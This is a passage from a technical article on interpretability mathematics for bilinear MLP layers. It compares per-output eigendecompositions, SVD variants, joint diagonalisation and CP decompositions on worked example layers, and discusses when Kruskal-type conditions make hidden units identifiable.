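There is no such simple rule for several outputs. A joint decomposition needs at least as many terms as any one output direction, since reading the layer along one direction can only remove terms. It may need more, as in layer A. Every nonzero combination of that layer's two outputs is a single product, but the outputs aren't multiples of each other, so one product can't produce both and the layer needs two.

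### Two kinds of singular value decomposition

Pearce and colleagues suggest another method for cases where a researcher has no output directions in mind. The first step is to flatten each interaction matrix into one long row, which gives a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. The singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes this matrix as

Σ_i σ_i u_i ⊗ q_i.

The output directions u_i are perpendicular unit vectors. The q_i are also perpendicular to one another as vectors, and each q_i is a symmetric matrix when reshaped into a square. The singular values σ_i are ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping the first r terms gives the smallest total squared error in the tensor's entries possible with r output directions.

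The SVD finds combinations of outputs that account for much of the tensor, but not shared input directions. The interaction matrix along u_i is σ_i q_i, which can have full rank and has its own eigenvectors. In layer C, multiplying the entries of Q₁ by those of Q₂ and summing gives 544 − 144 − 144 − 256 = 0. The two rows are therefore already perpendicular, and the SVD leaves the outputs as they are, with singular values of about 41 and 28. Decomposing each output's matrix then gives the same eigenvectors as before, and the directions of the hidden units don't appear. When Pearce and colleagues applied the method to a digit classifier, the leading output directions contrasted groups of digits, but each direction again had its own eigenvectors.

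The full higher-order SVD also finds one perpendicular basis for the inputs. It flattens the tensor along an input index as well, and the basis vectors are the eigenvectors of Σ_k Q_k². Both input indices get the same basis because the slices are symmetric. In the new coordinates y, each output is a sum of terms G_ijk y_j y_k, where the coefficients G form the core. The higher-order SVD is a special case of the Tucker decomposition, which multiplies a core by one matrix for each index.

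The core is usually not diagonal, so the new coordinates still interact. For layer C, the shared input basis lies along (2, 1) and (1, −2). With y₁ = (2x₁ + x₂)/√5 and y₂ = (x₁ − 2x₂)/√5, the outputs are

output 1 = 40y₁² + 10y₂²,
output 2 = 40y₁y₂.

Output 1 has no cross term, and output 2 has only a cross term. The higher-order SVD is better for finding which part of the input space the layer uses. If a layer's outputs don't depend on most input directions, the core is small, and a researcher can look for a CP or block-term decomposition within it.

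Borsoi and colleagues note that Tucker decompositions are tractable to compute but not unique, because changing the core can offset a change of basis. The higher-order SVD reduces this freedom by requiring the vectors in each basis to be perpendicular and ordered by singular value.

### One basis that nearly diagonalises every output

Joint diagonalisation looks for a single set of input directions that removes the cross terms from all outputs. In the orthogonal version, the directions are the perpendicular columns of a matrix V, chosen to minimise the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of VᵀQ_kV over all outputs k. A common algorithm starts from a basis and repeatedly rotates two coordinates at a time by the angle that reduces this sum the most.

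The sum can reach zero only if the interaction matrices commute, that is, if Q_jQ_k = Q_kQ_j for every pair. In layer C they don't, so the sum stays above zero. The best perpendicular directions lie along (3, −1) and (1, 3), the eigenvectors of output 2, and they leave output 1 with a cross term. The higher-order SVD instead gave the eigenvectors of output 1. Both methods give the two outputs a shared perpendicular basis, but the higher-order SVD is designed to capture as much of the tensor as possible with few directions, whereas joint diagonalisation is designed to reduce the cross terms.

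The other version doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular. The goal is to find an invertible matrix W that makes every WᵀQ_kW nearly diagonal. The lengths of W's columns must be fixed, because shrinking W would otherwise make the off-diagonal entries small without making them any smaller relative to the diagonal ones. If each WᵀQ_kW is exactly a diagonal matrix Δ_k, setting L = W⁻¹ gives Q_k = LᵀΔ_kL, the formula for a tied layer with as many hidden units as inputs. This is possible for layer C, where the coordinates s₁ = 5x₁ and s₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ remove every cross term.

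The table compares the methods on layer C, with z₁ = (3x₁ − x₂)/√10 and z₂ = (x₁ + 3x₂)/√10.

| Method | Input directions | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-output eigenvectors, or flattened SVD | (2, 1), (1, −2) for output 1; (3, −1), (1, 3) for output 2 | 40y₁² + 10y₂² | 20z₁² − 20z₂² |
| Higher-order SVD | (2, 1), (1, −2) | 40y₁² + 10y₂² | 40y₁y₂ |
| Orthogonal joint diagonalisation | (3, −1), (1, 3) | 25z₁² + 25z₂² + 30z₁z₂ | 20z₁² − 20z₂² |
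| CP, or joint diagonalisation without orthogonality | (5, 0), (3, 4) | s₁² + s₂² | s₁² − s₂² |

All four rows describe the same function exactly. The results of either SVD and of orthogonal joint diagonalisation depend on the input coordinates, as the per-output eigenvectors do, and can also change when one output is rescaled. An exact CP or block-term decomposition doesn't depend on these choices, because its factors l_h·x keep their values in any input coordinates, and an invertible change of output coordinates multiplies every d_h by the same matrix.

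Joint diagonalisation allows at most one square per input dimension, a limit that CP doesn't have. The TinyStories layers have four times as many hidden units as inputs, so one set of nearly diagonalising directions can generally only approximate such a layer.

### Finding the hidden units from two interaction matrices

When a tied layer has as many hidden units as inputs and the vectors l_h are linearly independent, an ordinary eigenvector calculation can recover them. Mathematicians call this simultaneous diagonalisation, or Jennrich's algorithm. It needs only two output directions. Their interaction matrices are

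Q₁ = LᵀΔ₁L and Q₂ = LᵀΔ₂L.

The matrix L is invertible because its rows are independent. If no entry on the diagonal of Δ₂ is zero, Q₂ is invertible too, and Q₂⁻¹ = L⁻¹Δ₂⁻¹L⁻ᵀ, where L⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Lᵀ. Multiplying Q₁ by this inverse cancels L in the middle:

Q₁Q₂⁻¹ = LᵀΔ₁L L⁻¹Δ₂⁻¹L⁻ᵀ = Lᵀ(Δ₁Δ₂⁻¹)L⁻ᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by Lᵀ on the right gives (Q₁Q₂⁻¹)Lᵀ = Lᵀ(Δ₁Δ₂⁻¹). The columns of Lᵀ are the vectors l_h, so this says that

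Q₁Q₂⁻¹ l_h = (D₁h/D₂h) l_h.

Each l_h is an eigenvector of Q₁Q₂⁻¹, and its eigenvalue is the ratio of the hidden unit's weights in the two outputs. Unlike an interaction matrix, Q₁Q₂⁻¹ is generally not symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. For layer C, this matrix has rows (1, −1.5) and (0, −1), and its eigenvectors lie along (1, 0) and (3, 4), the directions of the hidden units.

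The eigenvectors give the direction of each l_h but not its length, which is arbitrary because doubling l_h and dividing its output weights by four leaves the outputs unchanged. Once the lengths are fixed, each Q_k is a weighted sum of the known matrices l_h l_hᵀ, so solving linear equations gives the output weights.

The algorithm separates two hidden units only if their weight ratios differ. If the ratios are equal, every direction in the plane of the two vectors is an eigenvector. With more than two outputs, the algorithm is usually applied to two random combinations of the outputs, which almost always gives different ratios unless two of the vectors d_h are parallel. If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, the higher-order SVD can first find the space that the l_h span, and the calculation then works inside that space.

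Complex eigenvalues are a sign that no decomposition into this many real squares exists. For layer A, Q₁Q₂⁻¹ has rows (3, −4) and (4, 3), so its eigenvalues are 3 + 4i and 3 − 4i. A tied layer with two hidden units would have real eigenvalues, so layer A needs more than two squares.

The same calculation can find the blocks of an untied layer if all the vectors l_h and r_h together are linearly independent. Each hidden unit has two input vectors but only one weight ratio, so the ratio is a double eigenvalue whose eigenvectors span the same plane as l_h and r_h. If different units have different ratios, the planes are separate. Writing Q₁ in terms of these planes isolates one block for each unit, and the difference-of-squares formula factors each block into l_h and r_h. The independence requirement allows at most half as many hidden units as inputs, whereas MLPs in transformers usually have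 more hidden units than inputs.

Differentiating the network is another way, besides polarisation, to obtain the tensor without reading the weights. *Tensor-based Multi-layer Decoupling* (De Jonghe, Usevich and colleagues, 2026) builds on an older method that evaluates a network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, at many points and stacks the results. If the network has one hidden layer, whose units each apply a function to a single linear combination of the inputs, a CP decomposition of this stack gives the weight matrices. For a bilinear MLP, the derivative of output k is 2Q_k x, so stacking the Jacobians at the inputs e₁, e₂ and so on gives exactly twice the bilinear tensor. De Jonghe and colleagues show that with several hidden layers, the stack has a more complicated form than CP, with additional ambiguities that link the layers.

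### Unknown ranks and best fits that don't exist

For layers wider than these eigenvector methods allow, researchers usually fit the components by numerical optimisation. They choose a number of terms, start from initial vectors, and adjust the vectors to bring the sum of the terms closer to the tensor. Borsoi and colleagues report that such local methods often do well in practice, but the methods can stop at a decomposition that isn't the best one.

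The number of terms is difficult to choose because computing the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) points out. No known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the tensor's size. The trained weights give an upper limit of 4,096 squares for a layer of the TinyStories model. That is small compared with the rank of about 87,500 that a formula from Borsoi and colleagues gives for almost every complex tensor with 512 entries along each side.

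Flattening the tensor into a matrix gives a lower limit on the number of squares needed, because the matrix's rank can't exceed the tensor's. But for this layer every such matrix has a side of length 512, so flattening can't prove that more than 512 squares are necessary. This leaves open whether a decomposition much smaller than the trained one exists.

An approximation also needs a measure of error. The simplest is the squared difference between tensor entries, but this differs from the average squared difference between outputs. If the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the average square of an error is 8 for x₁² + x₂² and 4 for x₁² − x₂², although their matrices have entries of the same size. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues build this average over normal inputs into their similarity score. They calculate the score from the weights without constructing the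 full tensor, so a researcher could use it to compare a smaller joint decomposition with the original layer. Real activations may follow a different distribution.

Even with a fixed number of terms and a fixed measure of error, there may be no best approximation. Suppose output 1 is 2x₁x₂ and output 2 is x₁², and we want to reproduce both with two shared squares. For any number n, we can use x₁² and (x₁ + x₂/n)². Output 2 is then exact, and for output 1 we can take

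n(x₁ + x₂/n)² − nx₁² = 2x₁x₂ + x₂²/n.

The error x₂²/n approaches zero as n grows but never reaches it. No other pair of squares is exact either, because both squares would have to be combinations of the two outputs, and the only combinations that are multiples of a square are multiples of x₁². So any approximation with two squares can be improved. As the approximation improves, the output weights n and −n grow without limit, and the two input directions become almost identical. These components would be poor candidates for features, because each makes a large contribution that the other nearly cancels.

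An untied layer computes these outputs exactly with two hidden units, x₁x₂ and x₁², but untied layers have the same problem with other functions. Two products can approximate the pair x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ and x₁x₂ as closely as we like, but can't reproduce it exactly. Tarasov and colleagues note that, among tensors in general, those without a best approximation of a given rank can fill a region of positive volume, so a randomly chosen tensor can be one of them.

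The difficulty arises only when we decompose several outputs together. Arefin and colleagues show that a single quadratic output has a best approximation for any number of squares or products. They also show that limiting the size of the weights keeps the error above zero in cases where unlimited weights would let it approach zero. A penalty on large weights can therefore stop the components from growing without limit, but the components then depend on the penalty's strength as well as on the layer's function.

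Numerical instability can be a reason to avoid a full decomposition. Ouyang and colleagues construct the tensor for their causal problem but don't decompose it all at once. They know in advance which variables each experiment disturbed, so they can identify and remove one variable at a time. A researcher with a trained bilinear MLP usually has no comparable information about the hidden units beyond the trained weights.

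## When do the two readings give the same directions?

Per-output eigenvectors match the hidden units of a joint decomposition when a layer is tied and its vectors l_h are perpendicular. In most other layers, including some with only two hidden units, the two methods give different directions, even though both reproduce every output exactly.

### One layer, read both ways

Layer E (the letter D already stands for the output matrix) is a tied layer like layer C, with simpler numbers. Its hidden units are x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)², so l₁ = (1, 0) and l₂ = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Output 1 is the sum of the two units, and output 2 is the first minus the second:

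output 1 = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²,
output 2 = −2x₁x₂ − x₂².

The interaction matrix Q₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Q₂ has rows (0, −1) and (−1, −1). The table lists their eigenvectors and shows how each reading splits the outputs at the input (1, −1) into terms.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 2.618 and 0.382 | 0.618 and −1.618 |
| Eigenvectors, in the same order | (0.851, 0.526) and (−0.526, 0.851) | (0.851, −0.526) and (0.526, 0.851) |
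| Hidden-unit terms at (1, −1) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Eigenvector terms at (1, −1) | 0.28 + 0.72 = 1 | 1.17 − 0.17 = 1 |

None of the four eigenvectors points along (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the two outputs have different eigenvectors. At (1, −1) only the first hidden unit is active, and it adds 1 to each output. The eigendecompositions split this unit's contribution into four terms, one of them negative.

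The eigenvector calculation for two interaction matrices does find the hidden units. Q₁Q₂⁻¹ has rows (1, −2) and (0, −1). It sends (1, 0) to itself and (1, 1) to (−1, −1), so its eigenvectors are l₁ and l₂, with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

An ordinary eigendecomposition can also find the hidden vectors if we read the layer along other output directions. The sum of the two outputs is 2x₁², and their difference is 2(x₁ + x₂)². Each of these has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector lies along a hidden vector. In general, a direction u isolates hidden unit h if u is perpendicular to the output vectors d_g of all the other units but not to d_h. Wide layers usually have no such direction. With 2,048 output vectors in a space of 512 dimensions, u can generally be perpendicular to only 511 of them, which leaves 1,537 units contributing to the output.

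### When one perpendicular basis serves every output

A single set of perpendicular eigenvectors works for all the outputs exactly when every pair of interaction matrices commutes. If the matrices share such a set, they must commute, because they are all diagonal in that basis and diagonal matrices always commute.

For the other half, suppose that Q₁ and Q₂ commute and that v is an eigenvector of Q₁ with eigenvalue λ. Then

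Q₁(Q₂v) = Q₂(Q₁v) = λ(Q₂v),

so Q₂v is either zero or another eigenvector of Q₁ with the same eigenvalue. If λ isn't repeated, Q₂v must be a multiple of v, which makes v an eigenvector of Q₂ too. If λ is repeated, Q₂ maps the space of eigenvectors for λ into itself, and we can choose perpendicular eigenvectors of Q₂ inside that space.

*Orthogonal tensor decomposition and orbit closures from a linear algebraic perspective* (Koiran, 2019) extends this to any number of symmetric matrices. If the matrices commute, the eigenvectors of almost any weighted sum of them diagonalize them all. A researcher with a layer whose output matrices commute could therefore decompose one random output direction and use the same basis for every output.

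Koiran also gives a quick test for whether two symmetric matrices commute. They do exactly when their product is symmetric. In layer E, Q₁Q₂ has rows (−1, −3) and (−1, −2). The off-diagonal entries differ, so the matrices don't commute and no perpendicular basis diagonalizes both. For matrices with 512 rows, the test requires 130,816 equalities for each pair of outputs. Trained weights are unlikely to satisfy all of them exactly unless something in the training favours it.

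For a tied layer we can trace the condition back to the hidden units. Since Q_k = LᵀΔ_kL, the product of two interaction matrices is

Q_jQ_k = LᵀΔ_j(LLᵀ)Δ_kL.

The entries of LLᵀ are the dot products between hidden vectors. If the hidden vectors are perpendicular, LLᵀ is diagonal, and swapping Δ_j with Δ_k leaves the product Δ_j LLᵀ Δ_k unchanged. Each l_h is then an eigenvector of every Q_k, with eigenvalue D_kh|l_h|².

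Perpendicular vectors are sufficient but not quite necessary. If the hidden vectors are linearly independent, working out Q_jQ_k − Q_kQ_j shows that it is zero exactly when every pair of hidden units g and h satisfies

(l_g·l_h)(D_jg D_kh − D_kg D_jh) = 0.

For this to hold for all outputs, each pair of units must have either perpendicular input vectors or parallel output vectors. Layer E fails this condition because the first factor is 1, so the input vectors aren't perpendicular, and the second is −2, so the output vectors aren't parallel.

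When the output vectors are parallel, the outputs share a basis, but that basis doesn't reveal the hidden units. If output 2 of layer E were twice output 1, both outputs would have the eigenvectors (0.851, 0.526) and (−0.526, 0.851), which match neither hidden vector. But in that case, the function wouldn't determine the hidden units either.

Decomposing a single output may not recover the hidden vectors, even when they are perpendicular. If the hidden units compute x₁² and x₂², an output equal to their difference has distinct eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are the coordinate axes. An output equal to their sum has tied eigenvalues, so any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is a valid set of eigenvectors. A researcher who decomposed only the sum could therefore report an arbitrary pair, although the coordinate axes diagonalize both outputs.

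A TinyStories layer has more hidden units than inputs, so its hidden vectors can't all be perpendicular. Its interaction matrices could still commute, but then the whole layer could be computed from 512 squares, one for each shared eigenvector, and most of the hidden units would be redundant.

### Hidden vectors that are almost perpendicular

When the hidden vectors are nearly perpendicular, the two readings may or may not nearly agree, depending on the output weights. Suppose two hidden vectors of length 1 are 85 degrees apart, and the outputs are again the sum and the difference of their squares.

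For the difference, the eigenvalues are about 1 and −1, and each eigenvector is only 2.5 degrees from a hidden vector. For the sum, the eigenvalues are 1.087 and 0.913. One eigenvector lies halfway between the hidden vectors, 42.5 degrees from each, and the other is perpendicular to it. The two outputs use the same hidden units, but a researcher would recognise the units only from the eigenvectors of the difference, because the eigenvalues of the sum are too close together for its eigenvectors to lie near the hidden vectors.

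Here it helps to look for one basis for both outputs. In the eigenvectors of the difference, with coordinates z₁ and z₂, the sum becomes

z₁² + z₂² + 0.17z₁z₂.

The remaining cross term is small, so this basis nearly diagonalizes the matrices for both outputs, and its directions are close to both hidden vectors. Matrices that almost commute can therefore have a good shared basis even when their separate eigendecompositions look unrelated. Comparing eigenvectors between outputs could understate how much the outputs have in common.

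A researcher can measure how large the remaining cross terms are, but this doesn't establish an exact shared basis. Koiran and Skomra (2019) point out a related problem in *Derandomization and Absolute Reconstruction for Sums of Powers of Linear Forms*. Numerical algorithms decompose a tensor close to the one they receive, and it isn't clear how to tell from the result whether the original tensor has an exact decomposition.

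### Changing what counts as perpendicular

Layer E fails the commuting condition in the coordinates x₁ and x₂ but passes in the coordinates x₁ and x₁ + x₂, which remove every cross term, as the corresponding coordinates did for layer C. Such coordinates exist for every tied layer whose hidden vectors are linearly independent. For these layers, the two readings differ only because the hidden vectors aren't perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

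Koiran and Skomra give a test for whether such coordinates exist. Suppose one of the interaction matrices, say Q₁, is invertible. A shared basis, perpendicular or not, exists exactly when the matrices Q₁⁻¹Q_k commute and each has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. With two outputs there is only one matrix to check, so the commuting condition holds automatically. Layer E passes the test, but layer A fails because its eigenvalues are complex.

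They also prove that the eigenvalues are real if Q₁ is positive definite, which means that all of Q₁'s eigenvalues are positive. Any two quadratic outputs therefore have a decomposition into shared squares, with no more squares than inputs, if one of them is positive for every nonzero input, as output 1 of layer E is. We can find this decomposition by changing coordinates so that Q₁ becomes the identity matrix, which stays diagonal in any perpendicular basis, and then using the eigenvectors of the other output's matrix in these coordinates.

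A third output can remove this freedom. If we add x₂² to layer E as output 3, the matrices Q₁⁻¹Q₂ and Q₁⁻¹Q₃ don't commute, so a joint decomposition of all three outputs needs a third square. Three vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other in any coordinates.

### Products instead of squares

In an untied layer, even perfect agreement between the outputs doesn't make the eigenvectors equal to the hidden vectors. Arefin and colleagues call l_h a unit's detector direction and r_h its value direction, and note that tying makes one direction fill both roles. An eigenvector is also a single direction, so it can match a tied unit, but a product of two different directions becomes two eigenvectors, as x₁x₂ did.

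Suppose the hidden units are x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. They share no inputs, so the interaction matrices commute for any output weights. Unless some eigenvalues coincide, every output has eigenvectors along (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1). None of these is an l_h or r_h, so the two readings give the same plane for each unit but different directions within it.

A researcher can recover the units by pairing eigenvectors whose eigenvalues keep a constant ratio across outputs. The two eigenvectors that come from x₁x₂ have eigenvalues of ½ and −½ times the unit's output weight, so the ratio of these eigenvalues is the same in every output where the unit appears. The ratio generally varies for eigenvectors from different units. Because this method compares several outputs, it is a simple joint decomposition built from per-output eigenvectors.

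### Counting the components

A TinyStories layer of Pearce and colleagues can have 262,144 eigenvectors, or 128 for every hidden unit. Writing them all down takes about 134 million numbers, more than 40 times as many as the layer has weights. The description is so large because eigenvectors and eigenvalues can represent any symmetric matrix, and each matrix is described separately, without using the fact that the same 2,048 units produce all 512.

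A sparse autoencoder increases the count further. For their language models, Pearce and colleagues mostly used dictionaries four times as large as the layer's output. At that ratio, this layer would have 2,048 output directions and up to 1,048,576 eigenvectors. Truncating to two eigenvectors for each of the 512 coordinates would leave only 1,024 squares, fewer than the number of hidden units, but the result would be an approximation whose quality depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall.

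When there are more output directions than outputs, some eigenvectors describe the same computation more than once. The vectors u_k⁺ correct for this in the formula B = Σ_k u_k⁺ ⊗ Q_k, which rebuilds the tensor from every output's eigenvectors. The formula holds whenever the directions u_k span the output space.

Suppose we read layer E along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third interaction matrix is Q₁ + Q₂, so it adds no information. Simply summing u_k ⊗ Q_k would give 2Q₁ + Q₂ for output 1, which counts part of the computation twice. The pseudo-inverse replaces the three directions by (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3). Output 1 then comes out as

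(2/3)Q₁ − (1/3)Q₂ + (1/3)(Q₁ + Q₂) = Q₁,

as it should. The rebuilt layer has five squares, two each from the first two directions and one from the third, although two squares are enough.

Pearce and colleagues justify their formula for recovering each Q_k from this sum by saying that u_k·u_j⁺ is 1 when k = j and 0 otherwise. This identity holds when there are as many directions as outputs, but not when there are more. In the example, u₁·u₁⁺ is 2/3. The formula still recovers each Q_k because the interaction matrices depend on one another in the same way as the output directions do.

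The pseudo-inverse corrects for overlap between output directions, but it doesn't make the eigenvectors of different outputs perpendicular. Each eigendecomposition only makes the eigenvectors of its own matrix perpendicular to each other, and 262,144 vectors in 512 dimensions can't all be perpendicular. Outputs that use the same hidden unit can also have similar eigenvectors. In layer E, (0.851, 0.526) from output 1 and (0.526, 0.851) from output 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.89, and both are about 13 degrees from the hidden vector (1, 1).

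Merging similar eigenvectors and treating the result as a shared feature would be risky. Averaging these two happens to give (1, 1) exactly. The other two eigenvectors are just as similar once the sign of one is reversed, but their average lies along (1, −1), which isn't a hidden vector. Neither average gives (1, 0).

The overlap also matters for experiments on inputs. An input along output 1's leading eigenvector raises output 1 by 2.618 but also lowers output 2 by 1.17. In Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier, an input along one eigenvector could likewise activate eigenvectors of several digits. To target one eigenvector among a chosen set, they used the corresponding row of the set's pseudo-inverse, which is perpendicular to the other eigenvectors in the set.

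### One output's causes, or one cause's outputs

Per-output eigenvectors make it easy to rank what drives a particular output, and truncating them loses as little of that output's accuracy as possible. If we keep one eigenvector for each output of layer E, the errors are 0.382 and 0.618. If we instead keep the hidden unit (x₁ + x₂)² with its original weights, the error is 1 in both outputs, but we need only one square instead of two.

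*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) uses this kind of ranking to explain how a network classified an image of a 3 that looked almost like a 9. An eigenvector's contribution to a digit's score is its activation on the image multiplied by its eigenvalue. The largest positive contribution came from an eigenvector for 9, but many small negative contributions reduced the score for 9, and 3 scored slightly higher. A list of only the top positive eigenvectors would have suggested 9, so a ranking is most useful when it includes the total of the small terms.

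Hidden units also contribute separately to each output, but a single output may depend on all 2,048 of them. They are more useful for finding which outputs a computation affects, because the vector d_h lists hidden unit h's weight in every output. In layer E, d₁ = (1, 1) and d₂ = (1, −1), so x₁² raises both outputs, while (x₁ + x₂)² raises output 1 and lowers output 2. Deleting x₁² leaves output 1 as (x₁ + x₂)² and output 2 as its negative. In the per-output reading, the same deletion replaces all four eigenvectors and changes all four eigenvalues, and neither output's list alone shows that the changes have a common cause.

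## When does the layer's function determine its hidden units?

Calling a hidden unit the common cause of changes in several outputs, as in layer E, assumes that the unit is a property of the layer's function and not just of one choice of weights. Layers A and B show that this assumption can fail. Whether it fails depends on how many hidden units the layer has, whether they are squares or products, and how their vectors lie relative to one another. For almost all weights, the function determines the units, even in layers as wide as a transformer's. But trained weights aren't random, and researchers have found at least one computation in trained networks that leaves the units undetermined.

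The comparison has to be with layers that have the same number of hidden units or fewer. A layer with a spare unit can always split another unit in two, because for every vector a

(l·x)(r·x) = (l·x)(a·x) + (l·x)((r − a)·x).

### Order, scale and swapping

As before, two layers count as the same if they differ only by reordering the hidden units, swapping l_h with r_h, or rescaling a unit's three vectors by factors whose product is 1. De Jonghe and colleagues write the reordering and rescaling of a CP decomposition as one permutation matrix and three diagonal matrices whose product is the identity. The same permutation acts on all three sets of vectors because each unit's vectors must stay together.

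In a tied layer, multiplying l_h by c requires dividing d_h by c² to keep the function the same. Since c² is positive, the function determines the sign of every entry of d_h, and so whether a square raises or lowers each output. In an untied layer, flipping the sign of d_h offsets flipping the sign of l_h, so the sign of an output weight is meaningful only together with the signs of l_h and r_h.

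Scaling also reduces the number of unknowns. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, an untied unit has 1,536 weights, but two of them only set scales, so there are 1,534 unknowns. A tied unit has 1,023 unknowns.

### Kruskal's theorem for squares

The best-known condition for uniqueness comes from a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. For ordinary rank, only one set of k columns has to be independent. The matrix with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 2 and k-rank 2. Replacing (1, 1) with (2, 0) keeps the rank at 2 but lowers the k-rank to 1, because (1, 0) and (2, 0) are parallel.

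*Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) gives the theorem in its usual form. Suppose a three-way tensor is a sum of R outer products, and collect the first, second and third vectors of the terms as the columns of three matrices. If the k-ranks of these matrices add up to at least 2R + 2, then no sum of fewer outer products equals the tensor, and the sum of R is unique up to reordering its terms and rescaling their vectors.

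In a tied layer with H hidden units, the terms are d_h ⊗ l_h ⊗ l_h, so the vectors l_h count twice. Writing k_D for the k-rank of the output vectors and k_L for that of the hidden vectors, the condition is

k_D + 2k_L ≥ 2H + 2.

A tied layer with 300 inputs, 300 hidden units and 10 outputs meets the theorem's condition if its k-ranks are as large as possible. The left side is then 10 + 300 + 300 = 610 and the right side is 602, so the function determines all 300 units. With the same numbers of inputs and outputs, the condition can hold for up to 304 units.

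The assumption can be hard to check because the work of computing a k-rank grows combinatorially, as Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) point out in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*. Confirming that k_D is 10 could mean testing more than 10¹⁸ sets of ten output vectors. But this layer needs only k_D = 2, so a researcher can check that the 300 hidden vectors are independent and then test 44,850 pairs of output vectors to confirm that none are parallel. Under the same conditions, the eigenvector calculation with two random output directions also recovers the units.

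Ouyang and colleagues use the same special case in their causal problem. The vectors describing how each variable depends on the others are always independent in that problem, so the decomposition is unique if no two variables have the same pattern of interventions. If two variables share a pattern, they enter every slice through the same matrix, and we can't tell from the data which influences the other. Likewise, if two hidden squares have parallel output vectors, their combined contribution to every output is a multiple of one quadratic function, which can be split into squares in many ways, as x₁² + x₂² can.

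Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so a layer that fails it may or may not have unique hidden units. For a tied layer with 8 inputs and 20 outputs, the condition covers at most 14 hidden units, but Domanov and De Lathauwer prove that the units are unique for almost all weights up to 21. Other layers fail the condition and do not have unique units. For example, adding x₂² to layer E as a third output requires a third square. The hidden vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) have k-rank 2 and the three output vectors have k-rank 3, so the k-ranks sum to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and the theorem needs 8. The outputs now span every quadratic function of two inputs, so any three squares along different directions can produce them.

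### Unique among squares, but not among products

The result for tied layers only rules out other tied layers. Let s₁ and s₂ be the values that two hidden units square. For any output vectors,

d₁s₁² + d₂s₂² = (d₁ + d₂)s₁² − d₂(s₁ + s₂)(s₁ − s₂).

In layer E, Kruskal's condition holds with equality, 6 ≥ 6, so x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)² are the only pair of squares that can compute the layer's function. But an untied layer can replace the second square with the product x₂(2x₁ + x₂) and compute the same function without adding a unit. Output 1 is then twice the first unit plus the second, and output 2 is minus the second.

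Identifiability depends on which layers we allow in the comparison. If an architecture forces L = R, it makes sense to compare only tied layers, because training could not have produced an untied one. If L and R are free and training happens to produce several hidden units that compute squares, those units are not identifiable.

### Two unique decompositions of one function

For an untied layer, applying Kruskal's theorem to the unsymmetrised weight tensor, Σ_h d_h ⊗ l_h ⊗ r_h, isn't enough to show that the layer's function determines its hidden units. Layers A and B compute the same function with different units, even though each layer's tensor satisfies Kruskal's condition. In each layer, the two vectors l_h aren't parallel, nor are the two r_h or the two d_h, so all the k-ranks are 2 and the tensor's decomposition is unique.

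There is no contradiction, because the two layers compute the same function with different unsymmetrised tensors. The function fixes only the symmetrised tensor, and infinitely many unsymmetrised tensors give the same function. The uniqueness result rules out other hidden units only for a given unsymmetrised tensor.

Kruskal's theorem doesn't help with the symmetrised tensor either. Each hidden unit becomes two outer products, d_h ⊗ l_h ⊗ r_h and d_h ⊗ r_h ⊗ l_h, each with weight ½. That makes 2H terms, so the theorem requires the k-ranks to add up to at least 4H + 2. Since every output vector appears twice, k_D is 1, and the other two k-ranks are at most 2H each. The total is therefore at most 4H + 1, one too few, whatever the weights. The theorem's condition has to fail because the two outer products within a unit are never unique. For instance, x₁x₂ can also be written as a difference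 of two squares in infinitely many ways.

### Finding the blocks before the factors

Treating each unit's symmetric matrix as a single block avoids this problem. Uniqueness then requires that the function determine the blocks and that each block determine l_h and r_h.

Lieven De Lathauwer proved conditions for the first part, and *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) restates and extends them. For a bilinear layer, the simplest condition is that all the vectors l_h and r_h together are linearly independent and no two output vectors are parallel. The blocks are then unique, and the eigenvector calculation described earlier finds them. This condition allows at most half as many units as inputs, so a layer with 512 inputs can have at most 256 units. Layers A and B don't satisfy it, because four vectors in a plane can't be linearly independent.

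Another condition allows more units if the output vectors are independent. It uses a version of the k-rank for blocks. Define k′ as the largest number such that the l and r vectors of every k′ units are all independent. With independent output vectors, the blocks are unique when

k_D + 2k′ ≥ 2H + 2.

For 512 inputs, k′ can be at most 256. With 510 hidden units whose output vectors are independent, both sides of the inequality equal 1,022 (the left side is 510 + 512), so the limit rises from 256 units to 510. If the inequality holds but the output vectors are not independent, De Lathauwer's result still guarantees that the output vectors are unique. The blocks may not be unique, and Domanov and De Lathauwer give an example of this.

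The second part always holds, because a product of linear functions has only one factorisation. Suppose that

(l·x)(r·x) = (a·x)(b·x)

for every input x. Whenever l·x is zero, a·x or b·x must be zero too. The inputs with l·x = 0 form a space with one dimension fewer than the input space. Two smaller subspaces can't cover that space between them, so a·x or b·x must be zero on all of it. If it is a·x, then a is a multiple of l. Cancelling this factor leaves b as a multiple of r. The other case is the same with a and b exchanged.

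This is a special case of the unique factorisation of polynomials. For example, layer B's first unit, (3x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂), is the only product equal to 3x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 3x₂². Once we know a block, the eigenvalue formula for a product gives l_h and r_h up to order and scale.

### Layers as wide as a transformer's

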